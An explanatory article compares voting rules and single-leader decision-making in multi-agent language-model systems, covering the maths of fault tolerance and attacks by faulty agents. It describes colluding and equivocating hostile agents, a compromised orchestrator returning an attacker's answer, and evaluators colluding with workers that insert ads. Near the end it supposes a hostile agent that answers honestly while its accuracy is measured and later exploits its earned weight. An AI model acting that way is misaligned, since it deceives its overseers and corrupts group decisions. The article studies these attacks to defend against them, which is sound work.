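# Fault tolerance of voting and single-leader decision-making among AI agents

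## Voting rules, single leaders and kinds of fault

Many AI systems now consist of several agents working on one task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and often its own tools. The group has to turn several answers into one, which it can do by counting votes or by letting one agent decide. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 such systems and found that almost all of those with a stated procedure used one of these two methods, more often a single deciding agent. Fault tolerance is a group's ability to keep giving good answers when some of its agents break down, guess or lie.

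The number of faulty agents is not enough to determine whether voting or a single leader is better. Suppose five agents must choose among four options, one of which is right. Three agents are honest, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The other two are faulty and back the same wrong option. If the honest agents err independently, their errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, and ties are broken at random, the option with the most votes is right 64% of the time. A single leader is right 80% of the time if honest and never if faulty. A leader drawn at random from the five is right 48% of the time.

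### Voting rules

The choice of voting rule matters even when there are no faults. The rankings below come from *Voting Rules*, lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026). The scores were added for illustration and are consistent with the rankings.

| Agent | Ranking, best first | Scores out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a 4, b 3, c 2, d 1 |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | a 4, b 3, c 2, d 1 |
| 3 | b, c, d, a | b 4, c 3, d 2, a 1 |
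| 4 | c, b, d, a | c 4, b 3, d 2, a 1 |
| 5 | d, b, c, a | d 10, b 2, c 1, a 0 |

Plurality counts only first choices, so *a* wins with two votes against one for each of the others. Yet three of the five agents rank *a* last, and it would lose 3–2 to any other option in a straight contest. Papers on language models often call this rule "majority voting", which is easily confused with absolute majority, where the winner needs more than half of all votes. No option here has the three votes that would require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Voting Methods* treats the lack of a winner for some sets of ballots as an important problem with threshold rules such as this one.

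The Borda count uses each agent's whole ranking. With *m* options, an agent gives *m* − *k* points to the option in *k*-th place, so the four options here get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from each agent. Option *b* wins with 11 points, ahead of *c* with 8, *a* with 6 and *d* with 5.

Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to the next surviving option on that ballot. Options *b*, *c* and *d* initially tie for the fewest first choices. Procaccia and Singh break ties alphabetically, so *b* goes first. Option *d* goes next, and *c* beats *a* 3–2. The tie-break decides the winner in this case, because *b* wins if *c* or *d* goes first instead.

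Minimax is a pairwise rule, meaning it compares options two at a time. It counts how many agents prefer each rival to a given option, takes the largest count as that option's score, and elects the option with the lowest score. The score is two for *b*, three for *a*, and four for both *c* and *d*, so *b* wins. An option that beats every rival head to head, as *b* does, is a Condorcet winner, and minimax always elects one if it exists.

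Range voting adds up or averages scores. It elects *d*, with 16 points to *b*'s 15, although four of the five agents prefer *b* to *d*. Agent 5 used the top of the scale and the others stayed at 4 or below, so one enthusiastic (or dishonest) agent outweighed the rest. Majority judgement, which compares median scores instead of totals, elects *b* again. Medians also limit the effect of outliers when agents estimate a quantity. If five agents estimate 48, 50, 51, 53 and 5,000, the mean is above 1,000 and the median is 51. Agents can still benefit from lying under a median rule, though. *Voting Methods* gives an example in which one of five voters changes which candidate has the highest median by raising a single grade from 2 to 4.

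These ballots produce four different winners, and the effect does not depend on tie-breaking. Procaccia and Singh also give a set of 100 ballots on which plurality, Borda, instant runoff and the pairwise rules each pick a different option. Real agents may rarely disagree in such patterns. When Zhao and colleagues had ten copies of GPT-4 rank the options in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions, six ranking-based rules all scored between 81.9% and 82.5%.

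### Four kinds of leader

Single-leader designs have little in common beyond the final step, in which one agent decides. In the simplest design, which Zhao and colleagues call a blind dictatorship, the group picks one agent at random and adopts its answer. The expected accuracy is the average accuracy of the agents, so this design is useful as a baseline but weak compared with other methods.

A second design puts the most accurate agent in charge. This is a much stronger rival to voting, but it requires knowing in advance which agent is most accurate. A study that picks the leader after grading every agent's answers gives this design an advantage, because a working system would have to choose its leader based on past performance.

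An informed leader reads the others' contributions before deciding. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the leader was an additional agent that saw the others' ballots. In *AgentCDM* (2025), several "Executor Agents" supply answers with supporting analyses, and a "Decider Agent" evaluates them and is solely responsible for the decision. The second arrangement allows content-aware aggregation, since the leader can weigh each argument as well as count its supporters. Either way, the leader depends on its inputs. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 75.6% with a random leader and 82.1% with an informed one, but 70.9% when Zhao and colleagues gave the leader random ballots instead of real ones.

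The last design is only partly single-leader, because the leader proposes and the others must approve. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe two such systems. BlockAgents keeps one leader through several rounds of debate and requires a majority, while Trusted MultiLLMN rotates the leader each round and requires two thirds of the voting weight. If the proposal fails, a new leader takes over. Approval protects the group from an absurd proposal, but Jo and Park identify two problems. A series of faulty leaders wastes many rounds, and a mediocre proposal can pass even when other agents have better answers. In their example, seven agents hold answers of varying quality, agent 4 becomes leader with a poor one, and agents 4 to 7 approve it.

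Rotating the leader does not by itself protect a group from a faulty leader. In *Consensus Is All You Need* (2025), a randomly chosen judge picks the final answer from the other models' submissions, and the role rotates between rounds. No other model has to agree, so a faulty judge decides the answer for as long as it holds the role.

### What can go wrong, and to whom

The mildest faults are unintentional. An agent may make random errors because the question is hard, or because the agent is so broken that its vote contains no information. Zhao and colleagues simulate the broken kind by replacing working agents with ones that vote at random. An agent may also crash and send nothing, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) classes as a halt failure. A silent agent casts no wrong vote, but the others have to decide how long to wait for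 it. Jo and Park recommend generous time limits, because models differ in speed and a slow honest agent can look like a crashed one.

Deliberate faults differ mainly in how far the faulty agents coordinate. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for debates between language models, separates three modes of attack. Independent attackers each choose their own wrong answer, colluding attackers push a shared one, and inconsistent attackers send different answers and evidence to different agents, which computer scientists call equivocation.

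Equivocation does damage when each agent keeps its own tally instead of relying on a central counter. Suppose that honest agents 1 and 2 favour option A, and honest agent 3 favours B. Two faulty agents vote for A in their messages to agents 1 and 2, but for B in their messages to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 then count four votes to one for A, while agent 3 counts three to two for B. The honest agents therefore reach different decisions, even though all three applied the plurality rule correctly.

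The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them "may do anything they wish", including sending different orders to different colleagues. Later usage varies. Avizienis et al. reserve the term for failures that look different to different users. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, call their hostile agents Byzantine but don't allow them to send different messages to different agents. Comparing results about "Byzantine agents" therefore requires checking what the agents in each study could do.

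Avizienis et al. distinguish malicious from non-malicious faults, which is sensible for tracing a fault's cause. The distinction doesn't affect a vote count, because two honest agents with the same misconception do as much harm as two colluders. Correlated errors therefore belong in any discussion of fault tolerance, even where nobody is attacking.

The harm a faulty agent can do also depends on its role. A faulty voter controls only one ballot, while a faulty worker can spoil the material that everyone else votes on or builds on. If all the answers are bad, even a fair vote will choose a bad one. Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, separates the two roles. In their simulations, faulty workers insert advertisements into answers and alter numbers, and faulty evaluators collude with them by giving full marks to those answers and zero to honest ones. The team's structure matters too, so *On the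 Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares linear, flat and hierarchical teams.

A faulty leader can change a group's answer without persuading other agents or having allies. In one *MADBench* attack, the compromised orchestrator ignores the debaters' final responses and returns a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. An honest leader can still reach the right answer when most of the other agents are faulty. Three colluders out of five would win any plurality count, yet Liu and colleagues found that they turned the final answer wrong on only 28.30% of the tasks that the group got right without an attack. In that benchmark, an honest orchestrator reads the debaters' responses and produces the answer, so presumably it often sided with the better-argued minority. Zhao and colleagues found that the informed leader was the first design to collapse as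 they added unreliable agents, but this is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result because they attribute the collapse to the failure of the leader itself.

### Three measures of fault tolerance

The most direct measure is accuracy at a given number of faults. The table below keeps the assumptions of the opening example and changes only what the two faulty agents do. Absolute majority means three votes out of the original five.

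| The two faulty agents | Plurality: right | Absolute majority: right / wrong / no decision | Leader drawn by lot: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none; all five honest) | 97% | 94% / 1% / 5% | 80% |
| crash | 92% | 51% / under 1% / 49% | 48% |
| vote at random | 83% | 69% / 5% / 26% | 58% |
| choose wrong options independently | 73% | 51% / 8% / 41% | 48% |
| collude on one wrong option | 64% | 51% / 19% / 30% | 48% |

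The last four rows have the same number of faults, but plurality's accuracy ranges from 92% to 64%. A leader known to be honest would be 80% accurate, which is worse than plurality against crashes and random votes but better against either kind of deliberate wrong answer. Published figures need some care because not all of them are accuracies. The attack success rate in *MADBench* counts only tasks that the group answered correctly in a clean run, so it excludes errors the group would have made without the attack.

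The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can force an arbitrarily bad or attacker-chosen output. One bad report is enough to do this to the mean of several numbers, while the median can tolerate bad reports until they make up about half of the total. DecentLLMs uses a related measure, the geometric median, for the same reason. Each evaluator scores an answer on five criteria, and the system takes the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors. This result remains reliable as long as most evaluators are honest. With a fixed leader, a single fault in the leader can corrupt the decision, but faults in other agents have no effect unless the leader uses their input.

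A voting rule with a high breakdown point can still lose a lot of accuracy below that point. Under plurality, two colluders in a group of five cannot beat the honest agents if those agents are unanimous, but in the table they cut accuracy from 97% to 64% because honest agents sometimes err and split. Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between two defensible plans, but not for a question with a correct answer, where a close vote can still produce a wrong one.

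Finally, the group may not decide at all, which Berdoz and colleagues count as a separate outcome. In their game, agents propose numbers over repeated rounds and stop when two thirds vote to stop. A run ends in valid consensus if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them proposed it at the start. It ends in invalid consensus if the agents stop without meeting that condition, and in no consensus if time runs out. When the researchers added hostile agents, invalid consensus stayed rare and the groups mostly failed by running out of time, so a test that scored only completed decisions would have made them look robust.

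Against colluders, absolute majority is right less often than plurality (51% versus 64%), but it is also wrong about half as often (19% versus 36%), because many close votes end without a decision. This is probably an improvement if a person reviews the undecided cases. If the agents are controlling something that cannot wait, a stalled vote may be as bad as a wrong one. Unanimity is stricter still, so any honest agent can block a wrong answer, but a single crashed agent prevents the group from deciding at all.

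## Theorems comparing a majority with the best single agent

With no faulty agents, the five voters in the last table reached the right answer 97% of the time, while each of them alone was right 80% of the time. A family of theorems explains why voting helped and when a single agent would do better. Most of them concern a choice between two options, exactly one of which is correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

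The French mathematician Condorcet published the first of these theorems in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its premises. The agents choose between two options by majority vote. Their errors are independent, so learning that one agent is wrong does not change the probability that the others are. Each agent is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. Under these premises, the probability that the majority of an odd number of agents is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

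Three agents reach the right decision if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.7 these come to 0.343 and 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. The table gives this probability for larger groups and other values of *p*.

| Number of agents | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.400 |
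| 3 | 0.784 | 0.575 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.593 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.247 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.679 | 0.174 |

To see why the last column falls, consider what happens when two agents join an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. If the group was about to be wrong by one vote, the newcomers rescue it when both are right. If it was about to be right by one vote, they spoil the decision when both are wrong. Going from 2*k* − 1 agents to 2*k* + 1, the rescues minus the spoilings come to

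C(2*k* − 1, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^*k* × (2*p* − 1),

where C(2*k* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from 2*k* − 1. Everything in this expression is positive except possibly the last factor, which is negative when *p* is below one half. More voters then make the group worse, and the best group is a single agent.

The expression also shows how quickly returns diminish. At *p* = 0.7, the first two extra agents add 8.4 percentage points of accuracy and the next two add 5.3. For weak agents, the gains are small from the start. A majority vote of 21 agents that are each right 55% of the time is less accurate than one agent that is right 70% of the time, so using a better model can improve accuracy more than adding many agents.

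The threshold of one half is specific to questions with two options. With more options and independent errors, a large group using plurality voting converges on the answer each agent is most likely to give. For example, if agents are right 40% of the time and split their errors evenly between two wrong answers, the group converges on the right one. If a misleading question makes a wrong answer the most common one, voting makes that error more likely.

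### Triple modular redundancy and the vote counter

Engineers use the same arithmetic to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as "an essential part of the process" of designing a machine. These lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, include the idea of passing several copies of a signal through a "majority organ". Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed a computer built this way. Three identical modules do the same work, and a voting circuit outputs whatever at least two of them report. If each module works with probability *R* and failures are independent, the trio works with probability

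*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

This is Condorcet's result for three voters, and it also reverses when each module is right less than half the time. Voting cuts the failure rate by a larger factor when the modules are more reliable. If each module fails 1% of the time, a majority vote of three fails about 0.03% of the time, because at least two modules have to fail together.

The reversal matters in practice because any machine's chance of finishing a job without failing can drop below one half if the job is long enough. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, one such computer survives the job with probability 0.37, and three of them voting at the end survive with probability only 0.31. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, tripling each one and voting after each stage raises the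 probability to 0.95, assuming perfect voting circuits. Similarly, when a group of agents works on a long task, voting on each step can help even where voting on the finished product would not. The analogy requires that the steps can be checked separately and that the agents' errors on each step are independent.

The circuit that counts the votes can also fail. If the design has a single counter that works with probability *R*ᵥ, the whole design works with probability *R*ᵥ(3*R*² − 2*R*³). It is more reliable than one module only if *R*ᵥ is greater than 1/(3*R* − 2*R*²). The counter has to work at least 89.3% of the time for modules with *R* = 0.7, and at least 99.03% of the time for modules with *R* = 0.99, which is slightly more reliable than the modules. If the counter works less than eight ninths of the time (88.9%), the design is less reliable than one module, whatever the value of *R*.

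The counter is a single point of failure because if it reports the wrong answer, the result is wrong even when all three modules are correct. This risk is small when the counter is a few lines of ordinary code, but when a language model reads the answers and names the winner, *R*ᵥ is that model's reliability. The compromised orchestrator in *MADBench* is a counter with *R*ᵥ close to zero.

Lyons and Vanderkulk also tripled the voting circuits. Each of the three copies of the next module gets its own voting circuit, so a faulty circuit spoils only one copy and the next vote corrects the error. If every voting circuit works 99.9% of the time, the computer in the example reaches its maximum reliability of 0.988 when divided into about 1,000 modules. At that point the voting circuits are as large as the modules, and the whole machine is six times its original size. Dividing it further lowers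 the reliability, which approaches zero as the number of modules grows. A reliability of 0.95 needs only 67 modules and 3.2 times the original equipment.

Tripling a component that feeds everything else does not always improve reliability either. Lyons and Vanderkulk compared one timing generator driving all the tripled modules with three generators that each drive their own copy of every module, with no vote on the generators' outputs. Three generators are three times as likely to suffer a failure, and after one failure both remaining copies of every module have to work. The single generator is more reliable when the chance that one full set of modules survives is below about 82%. An orchestrator that sends instructions to every worker plays a similar role to the generator, so adding orchestrators without a vote between them could reduce reliability.

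Some error remains however many stages of voting there are, because the last component may invert a correct result. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, Evans and Schulman (2003) describe a model in which each component inverts its output with probability *ε*, so the whole circuit's error rate can't be lower than *ε*. Von Neumann noticed that if a three-input majority component has an *ε* of one sixth or more, its output is always less reliable than its inputs, so repeated voting loses information. Evans and Schulman's formula gives a limit of 7/30, or about 23%, for five inputs. More voters thus allow the component that counts the votes to be noisier, but the final error rate still can't fall below *ε*.

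### Weighting votes by accuracy

Condorcet's agents are equally accurate, so there is no best agent to compare the group with. Suppose instead that agent *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*, that errors are still independent, that the two options are equally likely beforehand, and that both kinds of mistake are equally costly. The agents in set A vote for the first option and those in set B for the second. If the first option is correct, the probability of exactly these ballots is the product of *pᵢ* over A times the product of (1 − *pᵢ*) over B. If the second is correct, the two factors swap places. Dividing one probability by the other leaves

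(product over A of *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) ÷ (product over B of *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)),

and the first option is the better bet when this ratio is above 1. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the rule is to give each agent the weight

*wᵢ* = ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*))

and to choose the side with the greater total. As Berend and Sapir (2002), in *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II*, recount, the economists Nitzan and Paroush showed that this weighted majority is the optimal rule, meaning the one most likely to be right for every possible pattern of votes. Their result dates from 1982, and Shapley and Grofman gave a similar treatment in 1984. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) identifies the rule as naive Bayes, a standard statistical method for combining independent pieces of evidence.

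An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero because its vote contains no information. The weight is 0.85 at 70% accuracy, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. An agent that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the rule counts its vote for the opposite side. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the example of two agents that are right 60% and 10% of the time. The optimal rule ignores the first agent, reverses the second agent's vote, and is right 90% of the time. Reversal works for an agent with a consistent misconception, but a hostile agent that learned of it could start voting for the right answer, which the rule would then reverse.

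Following a single leader is optimal when the leader's weight exceeds the sum of all the other weights, because the others then cannot outvote it even if they all agree. With two agents, the more accurate one always meets this condition, so adding the weaker agent's vote never improves the decision. With three agents, whether the most accurate one meets it depends on how much less accurate the other two are.

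| Accuracies | Best agent's weight | Sum of the other weights | Best agent alone | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.20 | 1.69 | 0.900 | 0.868 |
| 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.77 | 0.900 | 0.928 |

The two methods differ only when both weaker agents oppose the best one. In the first row, the best agent is right and the others are both wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. The reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Following the majority is therefore 3.2 percentage points less accurate than following the best agent. In the last row, the two probabilities are 0.036 and 0.064, so following the majority is 2.8 percentage points more accurate.

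For three agents that are all better than chance, the best agent alone and a simple majority are the only two rules worth considering, because any set of weights produces the same decisions as one of them. The number of distinct weighted rules grows very quickly as agents are added. Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, list 7 for five agents and 172,958 for nine. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a five-agent rule that gives two agents a weight of 1/3 each and the other three 1/9 each. If the first two are right 90% of the time and the others 60%, one of the best agents alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two stronger agents when they agree and the majority of the three weaker agents when they don't.

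These results also imply that a leader that sees only the other agents' ballots can do no better than the log-odds rule, which a short program could apply just as well. To beat the weighted vote, the leader needs information that the ballots leave out, such as the agents' reasoning or evidence. This is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of designs in which a leader picks from a list of bare answers.

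### When the best agent is uncertain

Nobody knows the true accuracies in a working system, so they have to be estimated. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* finds that under a frequentist approach, which makes no prior assumption about the accuracies, no single empirical rule is optimal. The log-odds formula is particularly sensitive near certainty. An agent that has answered all ten of its test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, so its vote alone decides the outcome. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure reduces the estimate to 11/12 and the weight to a more reasonable 2.4. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), other agents act as judges and score each expert by the log-odds of its perceived accuracy. This spreads the responsibility for the weights, but the result depends on how well the agents judge.

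Putting the wrong agent in charge usually lowers accuracy more than counting all votes equally. In the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, an equal vote is 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the best agent, while either of the other agents is 20 points less accurate. If the designer identifies the best agent with probability *c*, the chosen leader is right with probability 0.7 + 0.2*c*, which exceeds the majority's 0.868 only when *c* is above 84%. Without good records of past performance, majority voting can therefore be the better choice even when following the best agent is optimal in theory.

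Berend and Harmse (1993), in *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information*, studied an intermediate case, in which the group knows how its members rank but not how accurate they are. They assumed that the members' accuracies were independent and uniformly distributed between one half and 1, and compared how often each rule was optimal. Following the top-ranked agent was optimal far more often than following a simple majority, especially in large groups. For five agents, Berend and Sapir report that following the top-ranked agent was optimal 19.9% of the time and following a simple majority 2.2%.

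Berend and Sapir warn against concluding from this that leaders beat majorities. A rule is optimal only if it gives the better decision for every possible pattern of votes. The hardest pattern for the leader is unanimous opposition from all the other agents. For majority voting among 11 agents, it is a vote in which the six least accurate agents all disagree with the five most accurate. A rule may handle its hardest pattern badly and still be right nearly all the time. The last two columns below give the average accuracy of each rule under the same assumptions.

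| Number of agents | Leader optimal | Majority optimal | Leader's average accuracy | Majority's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 2.2% | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 5% | under 1% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| 9 | under 1% | under 1% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 15 | under 1% | under 1% | 96.9% | 98.3% |

The leader's advantage is never more than about three points, and the majority overtakes the leader at nine agents. The leader's figures assume that the ranking is correct. The leader looks like the better choice for small groups with a reliable ranking, but I think a vote is safer for larger groups or where the ranking is doubtful.

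The spread of accuracies also matters. Berend and Sapir varied it while keeping every agent better than chance. When five agents average about 60% accuracy, and a few are good but most barely beat a coin toss, following the leader is optimal 74% of the time and majority voting almost never is. When the average is about 95%, following the leader is almost never optimal and majority voting is optimal 40% of the time. Copies of one strong model are more like the 95% group, although their errors are less likely to be independent.

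A compromise between majority voting and following the best agent often beats both. In the five-agent case with evenly spread accuracies, the rule that is most often optimal (22.9% of the time) gives the agents weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 in order of rank. The group follows its best agent unless the next three all disagree, which keeps most of the benefit of a good leader and lets those three overrule a bad decision.

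### Noise stability

Another way to compare a vote with a leader, besides accuracy, is by how often small random faults change the decision, whether or not it was correct. Suppose each agent's ballot is a fair coin flip, and a fault then alters each ballot independently with probability *e*. A leader's decision depends on one ballot, so it changes with probability *e*. The outcome of a majority vote among many agents changes with probability about arccos(1 − 2*e*)/π, which is considerably higher when *e* is small.

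| Chance that each ballot changes | Leader's decision changes | Majority of three changes | Large majority changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 13.6% | 20.5% |

The reason is that votes decided by coin flips tend to be close. Among *n* such ballots, the typical margin between the two options is about √*n*. The faults alter about *en* ballots, but some of these changes cancel out, so the margin typically shifts by about 2√(*en*). The shift is therefore about 2√*e* times the margin, whatever the size of the group, so adding more voters doesn't help. The exact formula comes from treating the margins before and after the faults as two normally distributed quantities with correlation *ρ* = 1 − 2*e*, which have opposite signs with probability arccos(*ρ*)/π.

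The noise stability of a rule is the average product of its outcomes before and after the faults, with the options coded as +1 and −1. A stability of 1 means the outcome never changes. A leader's stability is *ρ*, and a majority vote's stability approaches (2/π) arcsin *ρ* as the number of agents grows. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) notes that no rule that treats the two options evenly can be more stable than a leader. This is because the stability of any such rule is a weighted average of *ρ*, *ρ*², *ρ*³ and so on, the largest of which is *ρ*.

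The comparison changes if no agent may have much power. An agent's influence is the probability that changing its ballot alone would change the outcome. A leader has an influence of 1, while each voter in a simple majority has an influence that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved the theorem known as "Majority Is Stablest". For any *ρ* from 0 up to but not including 1, and any small margin *δ*, there is a limit *τ* such that every rule that favours neither option and gives no agent an influence above *τ* has a stability of at most

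(2/π) arcsin *ρ* + *δ*.

Among rules that give each agent little influence, none is appreciably more stable than a large simple majority. The proof replaces the coin-flip ballots with normally distributed variables, for which the problem is easier, and shows that the replacement makes almost no difference when influences are small. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) adds that the only low-influence rules that nearly match the stability of a large simple majority are close to weighted majorities. A designer who wants appreciably more stability has to give some agents more influence.

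Mossel and colleagues also derive a consequence for groups with three options. If the agents rank the options at random and the group settles each pair by majority vote, a large group gets a consistent ranking about 91.2% of the time. In the remaining cases the majority preferences form a cycle, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, so there is no Condorcet winner. No other rule with low influences does appreciably better, provided it treats the options evenly and reverses its decision when every ballot is reversed. A single leader with a consistent ranking never produces a cycle.

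All of this assumes that the ballots are coin flips, which poorly describes agents that know something about the question. Suppose 101 agents are each right 70% of the time, and faults alter 5% of their ballots. The faults reduce the expected margin from about 40 votes to about 36. They change the majority's decision less than once in 1,000 votes, but still change a leader's decision 5% of the time. Because each agent is more likely to be right than wrong, the expected margin grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation grows only with √*n*. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* notes that a majority can reveal the truth from rather weak individual signals, provided they are independent.

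The majority becomes more stable than the leader only in larger groups. With five agents, each 70% accurate, the same faults change the majority's decision 6.2% of the time, slightly more often than they change the leader's. The majority is still much more accurate. The faults reduce its accuracy from 83.7% to 80.9%, and the leader's from 70% to 68%. Stability is a poor substitute for accuracy, since a leader that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly stable. Stability matters most when the agents are almost evenly divided, because a vote may then give different answers on different runs.

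### Shared causes and hostile voters

Independence is the premise most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods. Language models can share training data, prompts and retrieved documents, so their errors may be correlated even when they vote without seeing each other's answers.

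Suppose we change the earlier example so that agents are right 80% of the time on five sixths of questions, and only 20% of the time on the rest, which contain a misleading feature. Their errors are independent within each type of question. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five is now right 79.5% of the time instead of 83.7%. A very large group gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy can't rise above 83.3%.

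Jury theorems can allow for this by requiring votes to be independent only once their shared causes are held fixed. But when those causes include misleading evidence, there are cases where the agents are right no more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, and calls the claim that huge groups become infallible untenable. The more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable holds under weaker assumptions. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* shows that even dependent votes combine well if each agent's vote has only a small "effect", a measure of how closely it is correlated with the outcome. If every agent copies one source, each vote predicts the outcome perfectly, and the group is no more accurate than the source.

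The theorems also leave out hostile agents. Condorcet's theorem treats wrong votes as random, but an attacker can concentrate them on close decisions or coordinate several agents. Optimal weights may make an attack easier because they concentrate power in the agents with the best records. In the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the optimal rule always follows the first agent, so an attacker who controls that agent controls every decision. A hostile agent could also answer honestly while the group measures its accuracy, then use the large weight it earns to influence an important decision later. Equal votes make the three-agent group somewhat less accurate, but they allow two honest agents to outvote a hostile one.

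## Theorems on how many corrupted votes each rule withstands

Worst-case theorems give the number of voters an attacker must control to force a wrong answer. Throughout this section, *n* is the total number of voters, and *f* of them are corrupted. The corrupted voters know the honest ballots and act together, and a trusted program counts the votes. If each agent instead keeps its own tally and faulty agents can send different votes to different agents, the limit is often one third of the voters, which is lower than several of the limits below.

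### When the honest voters agree

The group is safest when all honest voters rank the right answer first. Under plurality, the right answer then has *n* − *f* votes and a rival has at most *f*, so the right answer wins whenever *f* is below *n*/2. Instant runoff has the same limit, because an option with more than half of the first choices is never eliminated. Bucklin voting counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until some option has the support of more than half the voters. Here, if *f* is below *n*/2, the right answer wins at the first count. Pairwise rules, including minimax and Copeland's rule, also hold until *f* reaches *n*/2, because the right answer beats every rival head to head. Copeland's rule elects the option with the most head-to-head wins.

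The Borda count fails earlier. An honest ballot may put the right answer only one point ahead of a rival, if that rival is in second place. A corrupted ballot can put the rival first and the right answer last, a difference of *m* − 1 points in the other direction when there are *m* options. The rival wins if

*f*(*m* − 1) > *n* − *f*, which simplifies to *f* > *n*/*m*.

Suppose eight honest voters rank four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and three corrupted voters rank them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Under the Borda count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place, *b* wins by 25 points to 24, although eight of the 11 voters put *a* first.

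Range voting withstands even fewer corrupted votes. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, honest voters may all give the right answer 10 and a rival 9, while corrupted voters give them 0 and 10. The rival then wins if 10*f* > *n* − *f*, or *f* > *n*/11. If the scale allows fractions, the honest voters' preference can be so slight that a single corrupted voter outweighs all of them. Telling honest voters to give their favourite 10 and everything else 0 restores the limit of *n*/2, but turns range voting into plurality.

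Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, give a general formula for rules that award points by position. If first, second and last place earn *s*₁, *s*₂ and *sₘ* points, the right answer is safe while the corrupted share of voters is below

(*s*₁ − *s*₂) / [(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*s*₁ − *sₘ*)].

The numerator is the lead an honest ballot guarantees its first choice, and *s*₁ − *sₘ* is the most a corrupted ballot can take away from that lead. The formula gives 1/2 for plurality and 1/*m* for Borda. Under the veto rule, each voter gives a point to every option except its last choice. The formula yields zero here because an honest ballot awards its first and second choices the same score.

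| Rule | Safe while the corrupted share is below | Corrupted voters needed (11 voters, four options) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, instant runoff, Bucklin, minimax, Copeland | 1/2 | 6 |
| Borda | 1/*m* | 3 |
| Range voting, 0 to 10 | 1/11 | 2 |
| Veto | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed leader | no safe share if the attacker can reach the leader | 1 |

Borda's limit of 1/*m* assumes that the honest voters all have the same second choice. If they order the wrong answers at random, an honest ballot puts the right answer *m*/2 points ahead of a given rival on average. In a large group, the limit then rises to *m*/(3*m* − 2), which is 40% for four options instead of 25%. But copies of one language model may well share a favourite wrong answer, so the lower limit is safer to plan for. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda scores, so it withstands any corrupted minority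 when the honest voters agree on the right answer.

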